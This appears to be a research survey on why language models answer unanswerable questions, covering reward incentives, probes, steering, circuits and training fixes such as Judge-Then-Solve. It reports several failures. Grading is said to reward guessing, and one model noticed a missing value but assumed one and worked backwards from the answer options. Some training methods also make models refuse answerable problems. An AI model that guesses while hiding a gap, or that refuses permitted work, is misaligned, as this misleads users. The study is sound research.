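| Model (2025 test) | UMWP refusals: ordinary / with SUM | GSM8K accuracy: ordinary / with SUM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% / 81% | 90% / 88% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8% / 85% | 90% / 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% / 79% | 83% / 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 0% / 4% | 80% / 80% |

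The reward explains why the mix matters. A model gets 1 point for a correct answer to an answerable problem or for "I don't know" on an unanswerable one, and nothing otherwise. Suppose that, given the wording of a problem, the chance that it's unanswerable is s, and that the model would solve it with probability p if it were answerable. Abstaining then earns s points on average, and answering earns (1 − s)p. Abstaining is the better choice when

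s > p ÷ (1 + p).

If the model solves 90% of such problems, abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering once s, the chance of a gap, exceeds about 47%. In ordinary training, every problem has an answer, so s is always zero and abstaining never has the higher expected reward, however odd the wording. When training includes SUM problems, a model can get more reward by learning which wordings indicate a gap.

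The formula also implies that if a model solves only 5% of a certain type of problem, abstaining earns more reward on average than answering whenever s exceeds about 5%, so the model may learn to abstain on hard but answerable problems. Accuracy on a set of 40 harder competition problems fell by 3 to 10 points with SUM. But the largest fall was in Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, which had hardly learned to refuse, so false abstention can't be the only reason.

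That model's 4% refusal rate also shows that rewarding "I don't know" isn't always enough to make a model say it. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only replies that a model sometimes produces. If this model almost never wrote "I don't know", training had few chances to reward it.

The much smaller effect in Tülu may reflect differences in training and testing. Its reinforcement learning used both mathematics problems and instructions that a program could check. AbstentionBench accepts many forms of abstention, while Shi and colleagues' reward recognised only the exact phrase "I don't know." in the answer box. Reinforcement learning doesn't have to reduce abstention, and including unanswerable problems doesn't have to harm performance in mathematics. Gu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on questions with missing premises, and found slightly better results on 450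 hard answerable problems when each model had eight attempts.

### Why scoring an abstention as zero rewards guessing

Most tests of language models reward guessing, as ordinary reinforcement learning does. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare the models to students taking an exam that doesn't penalise wrong answers. A correct answer scores 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know".

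Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so they may favour one that guesses. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it answered more than three-quarters of the questions wrongly. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

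A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t) points, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, for example, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 60% sure would then lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it should abstain.

Models abstain more when the prompt states a higher penalty for wrong answers, but they can still answer too often. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA with different stated penalties. With penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four had negative scores, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. The incentive probably works mainly by affecting how models are trained and which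 ones are released, rather than through a calculation the model makes during the test.

If the argument holds for word problems, training on answerable questions alone should reduce abstention, and giving credit for abstaining should restore it. Shi and colleagues' results fit both predictions in three of their four models. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* similarly argues that rewarding final answers teaches a model a general habit of answering, which it carries over to questions it should decline.

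However, the calculation assumes that every question has a correct answer. Kalai and colleagues' formal version requires at least one definite answer to earn a point, and an unanswerable question breaks that condition. A model can work out with certainty that the sandwich problem without its egg sentence doesn't determine the price, whereas a guess at a forgotten birthday could be right. If no answer can earn a point, guessing and abstaining both score zero, so the grading doesn't reward guessing.

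A model again has reason to guess if it treats the question as part of an exam with an answer key. One AbstentionBench problem is to find how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down when it is 3 metres above the ground, but the problem omits the ladder's length and the speed of its base. In its working, s1.1 wrote that the length was missing and suggested that the question came from an exam. It tried 5 metres because that length is common in textbooks, worked backwards from the four options, and chose one. This single example can't establish that grading caused the behaviour.

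Grading is also a poor explanation for differences between models. Developers compete on many of the same benchmarks, most of which give no credit for abstaining. Yet DeepSeek R1 abstained on 16.5% of Fan and colleagues' incomplete problems, and o1 on 55.7%.

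## Finding out whether the model noticed that information was missing

A model that gives an unsupported answer may not have noticed that information was missing, or it may have noticed and answered anyway. In Ouyang's test, GPT-4o misread a price and apparently overlooked the gap, whereas s1.1 noted that a ladder's length was missing but guessed it anyway. An incentive to guess might explain s1.1's answer but not GPT-4o's misreading. Abstention recall counts both replies as failures to abstain, so researchers read the model's written working or measure its internal activity to tell them apart.

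### What the written working reveals

Gu and colleagues score a model's working and its final answer separately. In one of their problems, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark and eats 2 slices, and the question is how many slices are left. The problem doesn't give the total number of slices. The answer would be 3 if the pizza had 12 slices and 8 if it had 24. A model that writes "the total isn't given, so assume 12" and answers 3 has detected the gap but not abstained. A model that uses 12 from the start without comment shows no sign of having detected it.

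A judge model classifies each response by whether it shows that the model detected a missing necessary condition. A separate prompt is used to check whether the final answer abstains. Dividing abstention recall by the detection rate gives the share of detected missing conditions on which the model abstained. This calculation works only if models never abstain without detecting the missing condition. Five annotators checked 200 abstaining replies and found no exceptions.

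The judge's decisions matched human labels on about 96% of 300 replies for each of the two decision types. But the judge's detection prompt states that information is missing, and Gu and colleagues give no detection rate for answerable questions. Replies from reasoning models also contain doubts about complete problems, so some of the counted detections may be routine hesitation.

In May 2026, Gu and colleagues published a comparison in which the leading models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of unanswerable questions, although they solved most of the answerable ones. The researchers then studied two open-weight reasoning models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded abstaining on unanswerable questions and answering the others correctly. The test questions covered mathematics, science, history and medicine. The paper gives the trained Qwen3 model's detection rate as 77.8%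 in the text and 69.4% in the tables, so the last row shows both.

| Model (2026 test) | Detected the gap | Abstained | Detected it but answered | No sign of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 45.3% | 18.6% | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| The same, after training | 64.7% | 52.7% | 12.0% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 52.9% | 21.1% | 31.8% | 47.1% |
| The same, after training | 77.8% or 69.4% | 63.6% | 14.2% or 5.8% | 22.2% or 30.6% |

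Before training, both models abstained on only about 40% of the questions where they had detected a gap. Even so, most of their failures showed no sign of detection. If the untrained Qwen3 model had abstained every time it detected a gap, its recall would have risen from 21% to 53%, and it would still have missed almost half of the unanswerable questions. Training reduced both failures to detect a gap and answers given despite detecting one, but it reduced the second kind of failure by a larger proportion. That kind almost disappeared with another method, Judge-Then-Solve, which trains a model to state whether a question is answerable before solving it.

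### Interrupting the working

A reasoning model can also fail without giving any answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* sorts replies to SUM's altered competition problems into correct abstentions, unsupported answers, and what it calls "cognitive fixation", in which the model is still working when it reaches the length limit. On one problem that uses an operation, ⊗, without defining it, a model stuck in this way wrote that the problem might lack information, then considered whether the operation was associative, and kept returning to the same wording.

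| Model (2025 test) | Abstained | Unsupported answer | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 16.9% | 27.8% | 55.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 21.1% | 25.0% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 47.2% | 16.6% | 36.3% |

All three models ran out of space more often than they gave an unsupported answer. The prompt allowed them to reply "I don't know" and told them not to introduce assumptions.

The researchers then interrupted the failed replies partway and asked for an immediate answer. They interrupted unfinished replies whenever the model wrote "wait", and they interrupted replies with unsupported answers at paragraph breaks. In more than half of the unfinished replies, the model could correctly answer "I don't know" when interrupted. The same was true for a notable share of the replies with unsupported answers, especially those from larger models.

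A model can stop at many points in a long reply, so one that occasionally says "I don't know" at random would sometimes be right. As a stricter test, the researchers asked the models to explain why the question was unanswerable, and found high rates of correct explanations. However, that request tells the model that the question has no answer, so a correct explanation shows that the model can find the missing information when prompted, but not that it had already noticed the information was missing.

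The models also said "I don't know" less often, and with less confidence, during failed replies than during successful ones. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* interprets this as the models being aware that information was missing, but too weakly to change the outcome. The difference could equally mean that the models noticed missing information less often in the problems they failed.

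### Reading internal signals with a linear probe

A model may also detect that information is missing without indicating this in its output. As it processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the question is unanswerable. Researchers fit the weights using labelled questions and then test the probe on new ones. They usually report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unanswerable question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen answerable one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

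Early evidence came from Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*. They trained probes on the activations of three models, with 11 to 30 billion parameters, at the first token of the reply, using only 800 questions per dataset. The probes could separate answerable from unanswerable questions, and a probe trained on one reading dataset also worked on others. In plots of one model's activations, even the unanswerable questions it had answered formed a separate group from the answerable ones.

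A program can keep several of a model's likely replies instead of only the best one. Slobodkin and colleagues often found that a lower-ranked reply identified the question as unanswerable, which also suggests that the model had noticed that information was missing.

Probes also work on current models. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, trained them on six open-weight models, using activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. When trained and tested on the same dataset, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98. How well they transferred to other datasets depended on why the questions were unanswerable.

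| Trained on one, tested on the other | AUROC across six models (2026) |
|---|---|
| SUM and UMWP, both mathematics | 0.77–0.97 |
| SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, both passages | 0.77–0.90 |
| Mathematics and SQuAD 2.0 | 0.38–0.94 |
| Mathematics and MuSiQue | 0.17–0.90 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank the questions in the wrong order. The wide ranges in the last two rows depend partly on which layer is probed. At a different layer, chosen for its performance on four of the six datasets, probes transferred between mathematics and passages with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.94. It is therefore unclear whether models have one general signal for missing information or several narrower ones.

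Vocabulary can't explain the results within SUM and MuSiQue, because a classifier using only word frequencies scored below 0.5 on both. The probes could still be detecting subtler traces of editing in SUM, where o3-mini wrote the unanswerable versions of the questions.

The signal also depends on the form of the question. Kamiński and colleagues built conversations in which a user reveals the conditions of a task one at a time, as a dog owner might give the dose first and the weight later. Probes trained on single questions typically classified the information as complete one or two turns too early. Probes trained on the conversations did much better, but no better than a classifier that counted the user's words.

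### Acting on the probe

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* applies probes to a reasoning model's activations as it works through a problem. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning progressed, and most exceeded 80% accuracy by the end. If the test had equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, a probe with that accuracy must identify at least 60% of the unanswerable ones, whereas none of the five models abstained on more than 54% of SUM's unanswerable problems. But by the end, the activations also reflect what the model has written, so if it has written "maybe the problem lacks sufficient information", the probe may be detecting that remark rather than hidden knowledge.

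The same study used the probe to trigger an instruction. Once the estimated probability that the question was unanswerable passed a threshold, a program gave the model an instruction that information might be missing, and that it must not make assumptions and must answer "I don't know" if it found a gap.

| Model (2025 test on SUM) | Abstention recall | Accuracy on answerable problems |
|---|---|---|
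| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 62.0% → 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 69.7% → 67.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 66.6% → 65.0% |

Most of the gain for the Llama model came from the wording of the instruction. When the program stopped the model's reasoning early without giving the instruction, recall rose only to 26.1%, and unsupported answers became more common. The comparison didn't test giving the instruction on every problem regardless of the probe's estimate, so it doesn't establish how much the probe contributed.

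In 2026, Tsvilodub and colleagues tried the method on Qwen3-4B-Thinking with a prompt that already told the model to stop if it identified missing information. With this prompt, the probe did not improve the model's abstention accuracy, which was 79.4% without the probe and 79.2% with it.

### Adding and subtracting a direction

Slobodkin and colleagues point out that information can be present in a model's activations without affecting what the model does. To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the replies change.

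Lavi and colleagues average a model's activations for unanswerable questions and subtract the average for answerable ones. Suppose a model had only two activations, averaging (4, 5) on unanswerable questions and (1, 5) on answerable ones. The difference, called a direction, is (3, 0), so only the first activation distinguishes the two kinds of question. They score a new question by how far its activations point in this direction, and classify it as unanswerable if the score is above a chosen threshold.

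A real model has many candidate directions, one for each layer and token position. Lavi and colleagues added each candidate to the activations and kept the one that most increased the probability of a reply beginning "unanswerable", the word their prompt told the model to use. The chosen directions came from layers near the middle of the models. The best threshold differed between datasets, so using a direction on a new kind of text requires some labelled examples to set the threshold.

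They then added or subtracted the chosen direction while Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B answered questions from four reading datasets.

| Change to the activations (2025 test) | Abstained on unanswerable | Abstained on answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Direction subtracted, at the greatest strength tried | 19.4% | 2.0% |
| Direction added, at the greatest strength tried | 96.8% | 95.2% |

The direction clearly affects abstention, but adding it made the models decline almost everything, which doesn't show whether it represents "the passage lacks the answer" or something closer to "decline to answer". Either would have the same effect on the replies. The selection method makes the second more likely, because it selects for whatever makes the model produce the word "unanswerable".

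Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, give another reason to consider a general tendency to decline. They calculated separate directions in Qwen3-4B for ambiguous questions, questions about invented people or things, and harmful requests. Asking when the film *Casino Royale* came out, for example, is ambiguous unless the question specifies the 2006 film. The directions partly overlapped, and adding or subtracting the direction for one kind also changed abstention on the others. A model's response to missing information may therefore involve some of the same internal mechanisms as its refusal of harmful requests.

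Their results also support using matched pairs. Directions from pairs that differed only in the relevant phrase had larger effects than directions from unrelated sets of questions, but adding the matched-pair directions still raised false abstention.

### The choice between answering and abstaining

Nguyen and colleagues (September 2026) identified the parts of the model that influence the decision. They tested ten models from five families on SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue and KUQ. KUQ includes questions nobody can answer, such as ones about future events.

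Just before a model begins its reply, it has a score for every token that could come first. Nguyen and colleagues identified 17 tokens that usually begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unknown", and treated all others as beginning an answer. They define the commit-abstain margin as

margin = highest score of an answering token − highest score of an abstaining token.

A positive margin means that the model's most probable answering token is more probable than its most probable abstaining token. On one unanswerable KUQ question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25. The scores are on a logarithmic scale, so the answering token was about 26 times (e^3.25) as probable as the abstaining token.

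The margin was usually higher for answerable questions. Its AUROC averaged 0.811 across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, and ranged from 0.640 for Llama 3B on SQuAD 2.0 to 0.913 for Qwen 9B on MuSiQue. But an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions had a margin on the answering side. The next table averages the ten models' results for each dataset.

| Dataset (2026 test) | AUROC | Unanswerable, but margin favours answering | Answerable, but margin favours abstaining |
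|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.79 | 39% | 22% |
| KUQ | 0.79 | 33% | 24% |
| MuSiQue | 0.86 | 10% | 42% |

The low error rate on MuSiQue's unanswerable questions again comes partly from over-caution.

Next, Nguyen and colleagues estimated how much each of the model's components contributed to the margin. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Every component adds its output to a running total, so the final margin is approximately the sum of their contributions. Some contributions push the model towards answering and others towards abstaining.

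To find the components that matter, the researchers gave each promising one an adjustable gate, from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on). They tuned the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they applied pressure to close every gate and, in a separate run, to open every gate. They labelled components whose gates stayed open under pressure to close as promoting commitment (answering), and those whose gates stayed closed under pressure to open as promoting abstention. The researchers call this set of components the commit-abstain circuit, and it contained 2.0% to 11.8% of a model's components.

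Components that promoted answering tended to come in earlier layers. Their total push towards answering grew through roughly the first 80% of the layers, whether the model eventually answered or abstained. It then fell sharply when the model correctly abstained, but when the model gave an unsupported answer, it kept rising until about 90% of the layers and then fell too little to make the model abstain.

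The researchers tested this account by strengthening the two groups of components.

| Change (2026 test, mean of ten models) | Unsupported answers | False abstention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Answering components × 3 | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Abstaining components × 3 | 19.7% | 41.5% |

Both changes mainly reduced one type of error while increasing the other. Multiplying the answering components' output by 1,000 almost eliminated false abstention, but multiplying the abstaining components' output by the same amount still left unsupported answers at about 26%. This fits the idea that the late correction is too weak to overcome the earlier push toward answering.

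The results of removing components fit this account less well. Removing the answering components should make a model abstain more, but in nine of the ten models, more decisions switched to answering than to abstaining. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these components also help to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, and removing them reduced the AUROC by 0.17 on average. Removing the abstaining components mostly led to more answers, as expected, but four models abstained more, some only slightly.

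The labels may be part of the problem. Each component is labelled by the kind of question on which it contributes more to the margin, so a component labelled as promoting abstention can push towards answering on both kinds. "Early push, weak late correction" describes the average pattern better than it describes what any one component does.

### A policy built on the circuit

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small neural network to decide whether to abstain, using only the contributions of the circuit's components. It was right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 points more often than the sign of the margin. A similar network that used the same number of randomly chosen components did no better than the margin, so the circuit contains unusually useful information. The first network also gained an average of 6.9 points on two datasets it hadn't been trained on.

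The method identifies over-caution much better than it identifies missing information. Most of the improvement came from fewer false abstentions, which fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. With equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, an accuracy of 81.4% implies that the policy still answered about 24.5% of the unanswerable ones, compared with 29.6% for the margin.

The results of these experiments may not apply to long mathematical solutions. None of the three datasets contains word problems with missing conditions, and the margin describes the model before it writes its first word, whereas a reasoning model may notice that information is missing only after it has started working on the problem.

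### Doubt about the answer and doubt about the question

The simpler approach of abstaining whenever the model is unsure of its answer often fails, and Wagner (July 2026) shows why. Five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters answered questions from SelfAware. For each question, Wagner compared the model's confidence, based on the probabilities it gave to its own words, with an answerability score from a probe on its activations. The table gives the averages for Gemma 2 2B, in standardised units where zero is the overall average.

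| Question and result | Confidence | Answerability score |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, answered correctly | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, answered wrongly | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Confidence separated correct answers from the rest but barely distinguished wrong answers from unsupported ones. The answerability score was almost the same for correct and wrong answers, but it differed for unanswerable questions. The other four models showed a similar pattern. Across all five, confidence predicted answerability with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.67, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for the probe.

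Gu and colleagues describe a geometry problem that asks for the probability that three points are all within a certain distance of one another but doesn't say how the points are chosen. An untrained model assumed the usual contest set-up and kept calculating, with little uncertainty about its next words. High confidence may mean only that the problem the model invented looks familiar.

The near-perfect probe scores on SelfAware exaggerate the strength of the answerability signal, because word choice alone predicts the dataset's labels with an AUROC of 0.87. Wagner therefore repeated the test on CREPE, a set of questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, some of which rest on a false assumption.

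| Signal on CREPE (2026 test) | AUROC across five models |
|---|---|
| Confidence, trained classifier | 0.50–0.58 |
| Word choice alone | 0.59 |
| Asking the model whether the premise is sound | 0.43–0.67 |
| Linear probe | 0.69–0.73 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.74–0.78 |

The internal signals still did best, but any cut-off on the probe's score that kept the rate of answers to false-premise questions below 15% also rejected most of the sound questions. False premises differ from missing ones, so these figures are only an indirect guide to word problems.

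### Whether models know that information is missing

The title *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* expresses a common conclusion from this research, that models know a question is unanswerable but don't say so. A successful probe isn't enough to establish this, because a probe trained on thousands of labelled examples can detect information that the model may never have learned to use. Changing the activations gives stronger evidence by showing that some related signal affects whether the model abstains.

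The claim also has to hold for the questions the model gets wrong, because a probe can score well overall by detecting questions on which the model would have abstained anyway. In the plots by Slobodkin and colleagues, wrongly answered questions were separate from answerable ones, which supports the claim. The margin gives weaker support, because with a mean AUROC of 0.811, an unanswerable question looks more answerable than a randomly chosen answerable one about 19% of the time. Even the policy trained on the circuit missed about a quarter of the unanswerable questions, and there is little evidence of hidden knowledge for those.

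If models had a great deal of knowledge that they couldn't express, reading it with a probe should work better than prompting for it. Kamiński and colleagues tested this by replacing a model's reply with an abstention whenever a probe judged the question unanswerable. This worked better than leaving the replies unchanged, but worse than a one-line prompt telling the model to abstain when appropriate. In the 2023 results, mentioning in the prompt that a question might be unanswerable raised Flan-T5's F1 for recognising such questions from 37.3 to 91.5 on SQuAD 2.0 and from 8.2 to 74.7 on MuSiQue.

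Gu and colleagues also told the two untrained reasoning models to check first whether they had all the necessary information and to say if any was missing, then measured the failures that remained.

| Model (2026 test) | Abstained | Detected the gap but answered | No sign of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 18.6% → 52.7% | 26.7% → 3.8% | 54.7% → 43.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 21.1% → 65.8% | 31.8% → 7.0% | 47.1% → 27.2% |

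The instruction removed most of the cases in which a model noticed the gap and answered anyway. It also led Qwen3 to detect many gaps it had previously missed, so Qwen3 had missed some gaps because it didn't check, not because it couldn't find them. About 80% of Qwen3's remaining failures and 92% of the R1 model's showed no sign of detection. "Knows but doesn't say" therefore fairly describes many failures under an ordinary prompt, but few once these models are clearly told to check.

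## Reducing the drop without refusing answerable questions

In the experiment by Gu and colleagues, telling models to check for missing information prevented many unsupported answers, but the models still missed many gaps. Developers can also train a model to look for gaps before solving a problem, or to ask for the missing information. A model can raise its recall on unanswerable questions by declining more often, so each remedy's effect on answerable questions also matters.

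### A system prompt that encourages abstention

The easiest remedy is a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. Kirichenko and colleagues adapted one from CoCoNot. It tells the model to reply "I don't know" when the evidence is insufficient, and to ask for clarification when a question is nonsensical, underspecified or based on a wrong assumption. In multiple-choice tests, it tells the model to pick an option only if the question contains enough information.

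The prompt raised abstention recall in both ordinary and reasoning models, without a significant loss of precision. Precision is the share of a model's abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions. If it stays constant while recall rises, false abstention must rise too. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, recall r and precision P,

false abstention rate = r(1 − P) ÷ P.

At a precision of 95%, for example, raising recall from 50% to 80% would increase false abstention only from 2.6% to 4.2%.

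Kirichenko and colleagues consider the prompt useful in practice but doubt that it corrects the cause, which they believe is an inability to reason about uncertainty. The prompt describes when to abstain, but the model still has to work out that a particular problem lacks a necessary value, such as a price or a weight. The failures that remained after Gu and colleagues' instruction support this doubt, although the instruction also led Qwen3 to detect missing information it had overlooked.

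A prompt can also work better on one benchmark than on another. Tong and colleagues tested one that asks a model to express its uncertainty. With this prompt, Qwen3-8B scored only 9.6 out of 100 on MPB, their benchmark of missing-premise problems, compared with 8.7 for a version trained only on answerable problems. On UMWP, the scores were 32.0 and 8.8.

### Judge-Then-Solve

Gu and colleagues' method, Judge-Then-Solve, makes the check a fixed first step. The model lists what the question provides and what it asks for, considers whether the information is sufficient, and then writes either ANSWERABLE or UNANSWERABLE. If it writes UNANSWERABLE, it must stop reasoning and explain what is missing.

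In Jenny's pizza problem, for instance, the model identifies the total number of slices as missing and stops. In a complete problem, Anna starts with 16 dollars, spends 4, buys two books at the same price and has 2 dollars left. The model finds nothing missing and calculates a price of 5 dollars per book.

The warm-up trains the models to imitate replies in this format. GPT-5.2 wrote 1,091 example replies to answerable and unanswerable questions, using the correct label for each question and the correct answer for the answerable ones. The models were too cautious after this stage alone. R1-Distill-Qwen 14B abstained on 11% of answerable questions, and Qwen3-30B-Thinking on 23%.

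**Reinforcement learning** then corrects much of that caution. The model writes eight replies to each question, and training makes the replies with above-average rewards more likely. A reply earns 1 point for following the format and another if its final answer matches its conclusion, for example if it abstains after concluding that the question is UNANSWERABLE. A reply that meets both conditions also receives a task reward.

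| Question | What the model does | Task reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | Abstains | 1 | 3 |
| Unanswerable | Answers | 0 | 2 |
| Answerable | Answers correctly | 1 | 3 |
| Answerable | Answers wrongly | 0 | 2 |
| Answerable | Abstains | −1 | 1 |

The penalty in the last row removes a weakness in the reward used by Shi and colleagues, under which a model could gain by abstaining on hard but answerable problems. Let s again be the chance that a question is unanswerable and p the chance that the model would solve it if it were answerable. Abstaining earns an average task reward of s − (1 − s), and answering earns (1 − s)p, so abstaining is better when

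s > (1 + p) ÷ (2 + p).

With the penalty, the threshold is 66% if the model solves 90% of such problems and 51% if it solves only 5%. Under Shi and colleagues' reward, the threshold in the second case was about 5%. The threshold can't fall below 50% with the penalty, so difficulty alone is never a reason to abstain.

**The length term** adds or subtracts up to 0.1 points, and applies only to failures. Among unsupported answers in the same training batch, the shortest gains 0.1 and the longest loses 0.1. Three such answers of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 tokens would receive 0.1, 0.05 and −0.1. This is meant to discourage long deliberation about questions the model should have declined. For answerable questions that the model fails to solve, the order is reversed, so longer attempts score slightly better. Even with the length bonus, an unsupported answer scores at most 2.1 points, which is less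 than an abstention scores.

Gu and colleagues trained both models mainly on mathematical problems from Fan and colleagues' missing-premise dataset. They tested the models on other problems from that dataset and on four parts of AbstentionBench, covering history, mathematics, science and medical diagnosis. The table gives abstention recall, false abstention and approximate accuracy on all answerable questions.

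| Method (2026 test) | R1-Distill-Qwen 14B: recall / false abstention / accuracy | Qwen3-30B-Thinking: recall / false abstention / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 18.6% / 0.0% / 92% | 21.1% / 0.0% / 98% |
| Instruction to check first | 52.7% / 0.4% / 89% | 65.8% / 1.2% / 93% |
| Reinforcement learning with the task reward | 52.7% / 0.6% / 90% | 63.6% / 1.0% / 95% |
| Warm-up, reinforcement learning and length term, but no separate judgement | 61.1% / 2.3% / 90% | 69.2% / 1.6% / 93% |
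| Judge-Then-Solve without the length term | 79.7% / 5.9% / 82% | 67.7% / 4.1% / 91% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.5% / 7.6% / 80% | 72.4% / 5.3% / 88% |

The accuracies in the table are lower than the published "correct rates" of 86.8% and 93.4% for Judge-Then-Solve, which appear to leave out abstentions. For example, after the warm-up, Qwen3 answered 76.8% of the answerable questions but had a correct rate of 89.0%, which would be impossible if the rate covered all of them. Each accuracy in the table is therefore the correct rate multiplied by the share of answerable questions that the model answered. If this reading is right, Judge-Then-Solve lowered accuracy by about 12 points for the R1 model and 9 for Qwen3, compared with drops of 5 and 4 points in the published rates.

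Judge-Then-Solve still reduced the drop from 73 points to −8 for the R1 model and from 76 to 16 for Qwen3. But it compared much less favourably with simpler training for Qwen3. Requiring a separate judgement raised Qwen3's recall by only 3 points over the otherwise similar method in the fourth row, and raised false abstention by nearly 4. Gu and colleagues ran each kind of training only once, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

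When the trained models detected a gap, they abstained more than 99% of the time, so most of their remaining failures came from gaps they missed. The R1 model missed the gap in 11% of unanswerable questions, and Qwen3 missed it in 27%. Judging whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it may make some gaps harder to find, such as the one in the polynomial problem based on SOOHAK, which only becomes visible during solving.

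The method also saves computation. Replies to unanswerable questions averaged about 350 tokens, down from between 2,600 and 2,800, and replies to answerable questions were at most half their former length.

The evidence on hard solvable mathematics comes from the models trained with the task reward alone, not from Judge-Then-Solve. Gu and colleagues gave these models 450 competition problems from Omni-Math and counted a problem as solved if any of eight attempts was correct. The R1 model's success rate rose from 76.7% to 77.8%, and Qwen3's from 86.4% to 86.9%. These gains are only five and two problems, so they are weak evidence of improvement. Allowing eight attempts can also hide false abstention, since a problem counts as solved even if the model abstains seven times and answers correctly once.

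Qwen3's replies to these problems shrank from about 44,000 to 35,000 tokens, and a judge model counted 40% fewer instances of unproductive self-doubt. The training apparently didn't damage these models' ability to solve hard problems. Judge-Then-Solve might do more harm, because it made models wrongly abstain more often on the ordinary test questions.

### Rewarding a request or a conditional answer

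For unanswerable questions, Judge-Then-Solve rewards only statements that information is missing. During training, its judge treated a formula with variables as an answer, so a conditional answer earned no task reward. Tong and colleagues (August 2026) reward conditional answers more than bare refusals, and requests for the missing premise most.

The program builds unanswerable training problems from answerable ones. A model separates a problem into background, conditions and question, then draws its solution as a graph, with arrows from the conditions through the intermediate results to the answer. The program alters a condition on the path to the answer, so the change is less likely to affect something redundant. It may remove a number or a relationship, make an exact relationship vague, replace one object with another, or narrow a condition. A model then rewrites the problem in fluent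 language and checks that it no longer has a unique answer. The program produced 120,000 problems, each with a record of what is missing.

Some of these alterations are more convincing than others. One MPB problem made by the same process is based on a question that defines [n] as the sum of the positive factors of n and asks for 11. Since [11] is 12 and [12] is 28, the answer is 28. The altered version defines [n] only for numbers below 10. Strictly, [11] then has no value, but many readers would extend the definition and answer 28. Training a model to label such problems unanswerable could make it pedantic.

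The model received a reward of 1 for requesting the missing premise, 0.6 for a conditional answer and 0.3 for a plain abstention. It lost points for supplying the premise itself, whether or not it said so. About 30% of the training questions lacked a premise. Tong and colleagues compared this training with two alternatives. One used only answerable problems, and the other rewarded "I don't know", as Shi and colleagues did.

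| Model (2026 test) | Answerable problems only: MPB / GSM8K | "I don't know" rewarded: MPB / GSM8K | Requests and conditions rewarded: MPB / GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.7 / 93.9% | 48.7 / 88.0% | 51.7 / 91.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.3 / 94.8% | 49.4 / 89.7% | 57.2 / 90.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2 / 84.2% | 51.3 / 83.3% | 53.6 / 81.4% |

Both kinds of training with unanswerable problems greatly improved the MPB scores, but the advantage of rewarding requests and conditional answers was smaller. A program that always abstained would score 50, so Qwen3-8B's score of 51.7 means that at least about 3% of its replies were requests or conditional answers, and Qwen3-14B's 57.2 means at least about 14% were. The shares may be higher, because failures on other replies could lower the average. Plain abstentions appeared early in training, while conditional answers and requests increased more slowly.

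On a simpler measure of abstention, with an instruction to say "I don't know" when appropriate, Qwen3-8B did slightly worse after this training than after the "I don't know" training. It scored 91.3% compared with 95.2% on UMWP, and 84.9% compared with 91.2% on SUM. Tong and colleagues also use the same ranking of replies in training and in their main test, so part of the higher MPB score reflects a preference the model learned directly.

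Accuracy on GSM8K was 2 to 4 points lower than with training on answerable problems alone. The study reports no false abstention rate, so that loss may include both unnecessary requests and wrong answers. On two broader tests, Qwen3-8B's score stayed at 59.0 on LiveBench and fell from 56.0 to 53.7 on SciBench, a set of university science problems.

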